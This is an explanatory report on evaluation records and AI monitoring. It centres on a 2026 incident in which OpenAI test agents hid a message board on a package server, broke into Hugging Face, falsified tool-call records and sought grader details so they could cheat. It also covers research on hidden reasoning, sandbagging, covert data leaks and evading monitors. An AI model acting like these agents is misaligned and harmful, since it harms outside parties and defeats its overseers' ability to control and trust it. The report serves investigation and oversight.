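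These figures probably make reporting look a little worse than it is. Both projects collect many results automatically, so they can easily miss a setting that appears only in the text of a paper. A blank can also mean that the evaluator didn't set a value. Recent versions of SWE-bench's standard test, for example, no longer set a temperature (which controls how random a model's output is). A record should distinguish "not set" from "not reported".

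Leaderboards differ in what they publish alongside the score:

| Leaderboard | Published with the score |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Cost per task, total cost and, from now on, the harness |
| SWE-bench Verified, standard scaffold | Scaffold version |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Agent, model and standard error |
| CocoaBench | Average time and cost per task, and total cost |
| BFCL (tool calling) | Cost, response time and accuracy by type of task |

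A scaffold's version number needs some explanation. SWE-bench compares language models using one simple scaffold, and it warns that results from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable. Version 1 read commands from the agent's written output, while version 2 uses tool calls. Plotting both on the same curve could make a change in the scaffold look like progress in the models.

The leaderboard converters that Batzner and colleagues describe don't carry over any field for exclusions or cheating. The EvalEval Coalition, which maintains Evaluation Cards, asks developers to disclose the reasoning budget, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. Those details would have explained Astra's two scores but not Sol's three estimates.

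Readers can rarely check one organisation's score against another's. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

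## Agent records as evidence: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A disputed benchmark score rarely does more harm than misleading people about a model. The harm was more serious in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark broke into another company's systems. Investigators had to use the agents' records to work out what the agents had done.

The benchmark was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to obtain a hidden flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some agents, mostly ones whose tasks were impossible, began using an internal server that supplied software packages as a message board. They also used the server to reach the internet and found other people's exposed credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they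 broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

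### Nine days from break-in to identification

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted a first message on the package server | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
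| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found that someone had taken over the server |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had replaced the server and resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security tool raised an alert |
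| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved |

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the company might have taken even longer to connect them to the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

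### Missing records or unread ones

Most of the records existed, but nobody read them or put them together in time. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. The responders' finding apparently never reached them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. This seems fair, and OpenAI accepts that some signals could have led to an earlier response.

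The training records also contained warning signs. OpenAI has since reviewed millions of training and test episodes and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one episode, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. This would have looked like progress on a dashboard that showed only the reward.

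However, a table of results by task could have helped OpenAI choose which transcripts to read first. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Counting each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The task grid that Du and colleagues built for LEGO-RL would show the unsolved tasks as rows containing only failures.

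OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for, so its claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of misbehaviour. Staff also have to act on an alert, and when they received one on 27 June, they let the run continue.

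When OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July, the new server contained none of the old messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date, and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI says responders preserved the old server's storage, so those messages may still exist.

### The transcripts and the message board

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in three visits, and the evidence grew each time they asked for more.

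| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

All the transcripts included the model's raw chain of thought rather than a summary. OpenAI chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which favours the parts the company already understood. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. This search found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. Some of these 1,196 transcripts were already in the earlier set.

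The investigators put the total at just over 70,000 messages and files, far fewer than the board's 1.2 million entries. Agents split files into pieces to post them, and about 87% of the entries were pieces of 5,855 files. The 1.2 million entries came from a store of about 20 million, and an OpenAI researcher helped check that the rest didn't look like deliberate communication.

### Tracing 100 messages

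The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity was in the transcripts. They randomly selected 100 board messages posted from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files. For each message, an AI system searched the transcripts for the tool call that had posted it, and tried other approaches if the first search failed.

It found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message or set up the script that posted it, but not the action itself. In some of these cases the transcript ended too early, and in others a reset had erased that period. It couldn't find an author for the remaining message. (The itemised results in the report add up to 101, so one of the small categories is apparently one too high.)

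Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. These estimates are reasonable, but the sample had only 100 messages, so the share with a recorded action could plausibly be between 86% and 97%, and the share with an author in the set could be as low as 95%.

The same method had shown how incomplete the earlier set was. The investigators sampled 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and traced only three to the 285 transcripts, though OpenAI searched harder and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, which suggests a true figure of roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. An investigator who accepted the first set without testing it would have missed most of the attack, even after reading all 285 very long transcripts.

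Tracing messages can't detect activity that is missing from both the board and the transcripts found by searching for mentions of it. Two agents that communicated only through another service, for example, would appear in neither. The test also gives more weight to busy agents, because they wrote more messages. An agent that posted once and then did something important could easily be missing without affecting the result.

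### Actions, coordination and stated motives

Investigators could follow an instruction from one agent to the next by linking the messages saved on the board to transcripts showing which agents acted on them. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Later, while one agent was active, it posted about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in.

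The linked records also show agents restraining each other, though rarely. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were using a system that other agents had broken into. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

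To study motives, the investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, and these were among the most common:

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
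| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had already found a way to produce flags without solving their tasks. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out about this check. OpenAI didn't run one, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

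Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. Fortune (2026) gave a simpler motive in July, reporting that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues' AI system labelled understanding the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. The labels also describe only the reasons agents wrote down, which may not be what drove their decisions.

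### Gaps in the evidence

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from points where an agent happened to see the time, such as when it asked the computer for the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from the known times around it. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Periods with many known times are overrepresented in the test, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy. OpenAI did supply exact times for 20 actions when asked, so it must have had those times somewhere. Storing an exact time with each action would take about eight bytes per action.

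Resetting an agent's container also erased the latest part of its transcript and its memory of that period, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought about finding messages that it didn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of their unauthorised messages on the package server, but the investigators didn't check this estimate carefully. They think other services carried only a small share of the total.

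The most worrying problem is that agents had falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but more ambitious falsification would be harder to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. These findings could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. Neither report explains the difference, and the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

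### AI systems as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, the full set would contain 2.6 billion tokens, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to go through the full set once in less than seven minutes.

The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

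Wijk and colleagues report several errors in their analysis. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool-call records entirely. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

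Results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and about 50% did under looser definitions.

Sol had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on its own conduct. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would be a useful check, but OpenAI would have to share confidential transcripts with a competitor. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

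The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI. Their conclusions are strongest where they could check an AI system's answer against something else, as they did when they traced messages to tool calls. Summaries of what agents were thinking deserve less confidence.

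### How a hash chain protects a log

A hash chain can show whether anyone has altered a log after it was written. Its hashes are checksums like the SHA-256 ones that the *StructRL* researchers stored for their files. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here *eᵢ* is entry *i*, *hᵢ* is its hash and H is the hash function. A toy version is easy to follow by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry and keep the last two digits. The previous hash for the first entry is 0. Suppose someone later changes the second entry to hide the fact that an agent deleted five files:

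| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent passes 12 tests | 12 | 12 |
| 2. The agent deletes 5 files (edited to 0) | 7 × 12 + 5 = 89 | 7 × 12 + 0 = 84 |
| 3. The agent submits 30 lines of code | 7 × 89 + 30 = 653, so 53 | 7 × 84 + 30 = 618, so 18 |

The edit changes the hash of its own entry and the hash of the next entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 18 instead of 53 and knows that something is wrong. But someone who controls the whole file could replace the old hashes and make the altered log look consistent, so the developer needs to deposit the latest hash with someone else at regular intervals. An outsider who holds the original 53 can also tell if anyone has removed entries from the end.

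The toy rule would be useless in practice, because a forger could bring the final hash back to 53 by changing the third entry to 65. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute with SHA-256.

Now suppose the agent deletes five files but causes the logging software to receive a false report of no deletions. The software writes 0 in the second entry, so the hashes are 12, 84 and 18 from the start. The chain passes every check even though the second entry is false, because nobody has changed the log since it was written.

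A hash chain would help to expose changes made to OpenAI's transcripts after they were logged, but the investigators found no case in which an agent had managed to make such a change. The falsified tool-call records were already false when the system logged them, so all of them would have passed the chain's checks.

### Separate storage and independent records

A developer should also keep the log where the agent can't write to it. Many of OpenAI's agents edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which a separate system recorded. The message board was less secure. Agents had gained administrator rights on its server by 13 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board much, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had copied the board to separate storage every day and given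 each copy's hash to an outsider, it would have been much easier to check for changes.

Separate storage doesn't help if the information is false when it arrives. To catch that, an investigator needs a record of the same event made by someone else. For example, if a transcript shows that an agent ran a harmless command but the target's log shows a file being copied, one of the two records is wrong.

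Independent records confirmed OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. These matching records are stronger evidence than any transcript alone, because the agents would have had to falsify records at both companies in the same way. Hugging Face later published its own technical account, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's.

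The two August reports can also be compared with each other:

| Event (UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main message board begins, 8 July | About 23:00 | 16:01 |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40, two credentials | 09:41, 14 credentials |
| Hugging Face server first reveals internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

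Three of the times agree closely. The reports probably differ by seven hours on when the board started because they define its start differently. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the board made test entries about seven hours before it posted a message. Neither report explains why one counts two credentials and the other 14. The reports aren't fully independent, since OpenAI's drew on the outside investigation, and the investigators took some technical details from OpenAI's timeline.

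### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of its safeguards and its response to the incident. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or test the research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

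OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases the others. Wijk and colleagues received OpenAI's last redactions and edits on 24 August, two days before publication.

These terms can be criticized as too restrictive. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was longer, but almost all the transcripts came from those days. The limits on subject matter seem more serious than the limits on dates. The most important question for accountability is why nobody stopped the agents after the warnings in May, June and early July, and the public has only OpenAI's answer. An outside investigator with a wider remit could have asked who saw the alert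 on 27 June and why the finding went no further.

The investigators view the exercise more favourably, calling it an excellent precedent and praising OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing data. Their report begins by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. Being free to describe the limits of their evidence also seems to have helped them. After they warned in a draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI gave them the nearly complete set of transcripts.

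The investigators also acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the specific findings than the tone or emphasis, on which OpenAI also gave feedback. METR took no payment for the work, so paying investigators from another source wouldn't remove this pressure. Investigators would need access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, guaranteed by a binding contract or a law that requires audits.

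## What recorded reasoning reveals about how an agent decides

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the raw chains of thought of more than a thousand agents, and they still couldn't be sure why the agents had joined in. Someone asking why an agent acted may want to know what it did, what it wrote while deciding, or what computation inside the model caused the action. Aggregate metrics contain none of the reasoning. A full transcript records the actions and the writing, but finding the computation requires experimenting on the model or examining its activations.

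### A replay view with the reasoning beside the action

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 360 game tasks for training and testing language-model agents. The agent sees each game as a grid of text symbols with a legend and chooses a named action, such as moving right. A replay view shows the observation, reasoning, action and reward side by side, along with the agent's memory if it keeps one. The paper's example is the last decision in a successful episode of the arcade game BankHeist.

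Replaying episodes can help explain an average. Episodes played by Qwen3.8-27B lasted 23.9 turns on average, compared with 72.8 for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suspect that the larger model goes straight to its goals while the smaller one repeats useless actions or reasons for longer. The larger model also scored higher on 270 of the 303 tasks, which is consistent with that explanation, but someone would have to replay episodes to confirm it.

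Recorded reasoning also helps to locate a mistake. Suppose an agent walks into lava. If its reasoning places the lava on the wrong side, it probably misread the grid. If its reasoning places the lava correctly and the agent steps into it anyway, something went wrong between the plan and the action.

In GlyphBench games, the same seed and actions reproduce an episode exactly, including its chance events, so a sceptical reader can check the recorded actions and rewards by replaying the episode. But the replay doesn't use the recorded reasoning, so it can't show whether that reasoning influenced the actions.

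### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reading the chain of thought helps catch reward hacking. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, follows a reasoning model during training on coding tasks. The model had learned two general tricks for passing tests without writing working code. It made the program quit before the tests ran, or it made the tests skip themselves. A second language model, GPT-4o, checked the episodes for cheating. One version of the monitor received only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also received the chain of thought.

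The monitor, GPT-4o, caught 60% of the hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and 95% when it also saw the agent's reasoning. The reasoning helped because the agent often wrote openly that it was going to get around the tests. GPT-4o was weaker than the agent, so a developer may not need its best model as a monitor.

The researchers already knew about both tricks, however, and detection may be worse for a hack nobody has thought of.

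### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got a much less encouraging result the same year, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
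3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges using the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers between attempts even without a hint. To estimate how many switches to the hinted option were due to chance, the researchers measured how often a model switched to the other options. If 30 answers in 100 switch to the hinted option and 3 switch to each of the other options, then about 3 of the 30 switches are probably due to chance.

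After this correction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments where a hint led to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to take the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. A dashboard for that run would show nearly perfect reward, and most of the transcripts would not show how the model had earned it.

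The two studies' results may differ because their tasks required different amounts of planning. Baker's agent had to plan how to defeat a set of tests, and it did much of that planning in writing. Following a hint takes almost no planning, so the model could easily do it without writing anything down. If this explanation is right, written reasoning is better evidence about complicated misbehaviour than about simple shortcuts or biases.

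*Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that researchers rewarded for biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality, gender or a similar attribute, but its reasoning rarely mentioned the attribute. An auditor could find this bias by comparing approval rates across groups, which requires only the log's per-episode rows.

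Newer models have replaced the two that Chen and colleagues tested, but the problem remains. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on misaligned reasoning while giving explanations that look aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes something similar in a current model. In one set of health questions, a planted change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning read as if it had reached them independently. Its final answers were more open about the change than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader should therefore compare the reasoning with the answer and not assume that the reasoning discloses more.

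Developers can try to train models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt has influenced them. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose doing this in an extra stage before reinforcement learning. Developers should note such a stage in the run manifest, because it affects how much a reader can conclude when the model doesn't mention a cue.

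### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect what an agent is doing from the record it receives. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two parts of it, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. A language model scores both, using a prompt that the researchers published. Several leading models scored well in October 2025.

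This check needs few resources, so a developer could run it on every checkpoint. But a clear and complete argument for a hinted answer could score well on both measures without mentioning the hint. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their method alongside tests in which a model deliberately tries to evade the monitor.

OpenAI uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which the evaluator already knows the right answer. A monitor reads an episode and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint changed the agent's answer, or which theorem the agent used on a problem with only a few possible solutions. The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything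 scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

*OwlSight* (2026), a paper by other researchers that presents a newer monitor of written reasoning, uses these tests for part of an evaluation covering 11 categories, including reward hacking, deception and sabotage.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using three kinds of monitor. One received only the reasoning, one received only the actions and outputs, and one received everything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of text with the two monitors that received the reasoning. It scored higher with the monitor that received only the actions and outputs.

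Much of the decline occurs because Astra writes less and more often writes nothing before acting. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap mostly closed on several tests but remained on others. Astra's wording also contributed. In coding tasks that were impossible to solve within the rules, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

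The higher score for actions is also only partly reassuring. In one test, both models had to leak the same confidential figures while writing a conference recap. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image data. Astra usually put them in encoded comments in the page's code, which the monitor found more easily. Astra tried just as hard to hide the leak but did it less well.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also tested abilities that could help a model evade a monitor:

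| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such instructions (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| 50% time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor of the reasoning, when told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

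In the first two tests, the model might be told to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something else. When OpenAI asked Astra to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug. It then gave the right answer, although none of the computation that found the name appeared in the text.

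The maths result helps explain how this is possible. Astra can solve much harder problems than Sol without writing anything down, so it has less need for written reasoning. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon. The institute also didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and it makes no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

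OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can disguise long reasoning as unrelated text. In one test, OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard maths problems during a coding job and hide the answers in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to the full record always detected the secret work.

### When the actions are enough

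Losing an agent's written reasoning matters less when its misbehaviour is obvious from its actions. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, because Astra rarely did so on its own. When the prompt didn't mention a monitor, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no reasoning, though OpenAI hadn't asked it to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack.

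Deliberate failure on a test is much harder to detect because it can look like honest failure. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of this, even with the full transcript. On coding tasks, it caught 2.1% of the deliberate failures that Astra tried to hide. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. A government that relies on a low score in a dangerous-capability test therefore has good reason to worry.

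OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra generally breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

This comparison depends partly on the monitor, because a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the two models would be equally bad only if it caught about 42% of Astra's. Such a large difference in detection seems unlikely, because serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data or disabling monitoring systems, is easy to see. It is more plausible for milder misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence, where flags also fell.

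### Possible causes of the decline

Astra became very good at controlling its reasoning during training, and OpenAI doesn't know why. In OpenAI's earlier research, a small open model's score for controlling its reasoning fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders reading the reasoning weren't a significant cause of Astra's improvement, and it doubts that Astra's architecture explains it.

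Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

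The decline varies across the GPT-6 family. On 22 September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra. Sol followed instructions about its reasoning 23.2% of the time, much closer to its predecessor's 16.1% than to Astra's 60.9%. It also didn't become evasive when told about the monitor. An auditor should therefore ask for results from the exact model under review.

### Who could read the reasoning

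If a grader lowers the score when the agent's chain of thought mentions cheating, training makes such mentions less likely. The agent may stop cheating or only stop writing about it. Baker and colleagues saw both results when they added their monitor's verdict to the reward. A little of this pressure improved the agent's behaviour, but with more, the agent kept cheating and hid its intentions.

Even a very small penalty can matter, depending on how training uses the reward. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, and the grader takes 0.1 off one score because of a remark in the reasoning. With the formula Du and colleagues used for LEGO-RL, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others get about +0.4 each. A deduction of 0.01 would give almost exactly the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. GlyphBench's training on many tasks leaves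 out that division, so a deduction of 0.01 has a tenth of the effect of a deduction of 0.1.

Training also changes the reasoning even when no grader reads it. In GlyphBench, every trainable token in an episode gets the same advantage, in both the reasoning and the action. Reasoning that tends to come before a success therefore becomes more common, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the agent decided.

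Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let graders read models' reasoning during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. The mistake broke OpenAI's own policy, and the company discovered it with a new automated system. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes, and that reasoning was exposed in 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

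Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but explains what it could have missed. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 1.5 in every 100,000 training episodes. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to leave out such remarks while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed something like this at very roughly 3%.

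OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning, and nearly all of them exposed more episodes to grading than the accidents had. The reviewer finds these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear faster than a confident tone. The reviewer adds that someone who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting wouldn't find the published evidence convincing at all.

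The run manifest should therefore list which parts of the transcript each grader received, and in what share of episodes. OpenAI could scan its past runs for the problem only because it had kept enough information about them. The exact input to each grader is also worth storing, and Zheng and colleagues found that transcripts usually leave it out. This input is stronger evidence of what the grader saw than a setting that is supposed to hide the reasoning.

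Even if a manifest shows that no grader had access to the reasoning, training may still have shaped it. Redwood Research points out that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits, and that rewarding final answers can also change the reasoning. Developers should also record where the training text came from.

Outsiders need to know which version of the reasoning they have received. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing but had no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. A blank in the log might mean the agent wrote nothing, the company withheld the text or the summary failed. The log should show which one happened, because the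 implications are very different, especially for a model that often writes nothing.

### Looking for the cause of an action

The simplest way to study a cause is to change one thing and run the agent again. The UK AI Security Institute did this with simulated cybersecurity challenges in which Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

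The transcripts alone would have been a poor guide to how Astra decides. In a group of episodes where violations were especially likely, Astra wrote about the limits of its assignment every time and still often exceeded them. It also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's actions. Changing the instructions showed that their wording made a large difference, but not what happened inside the model.

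Researchers can read a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it works. The Jacobian lens, a method Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), translates the activations at one layer into a list of words the model is more likely to produce, now or later.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations at layer *ℓ* would alter those at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

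*J_ℓ* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for all *t′* ≥ *t*

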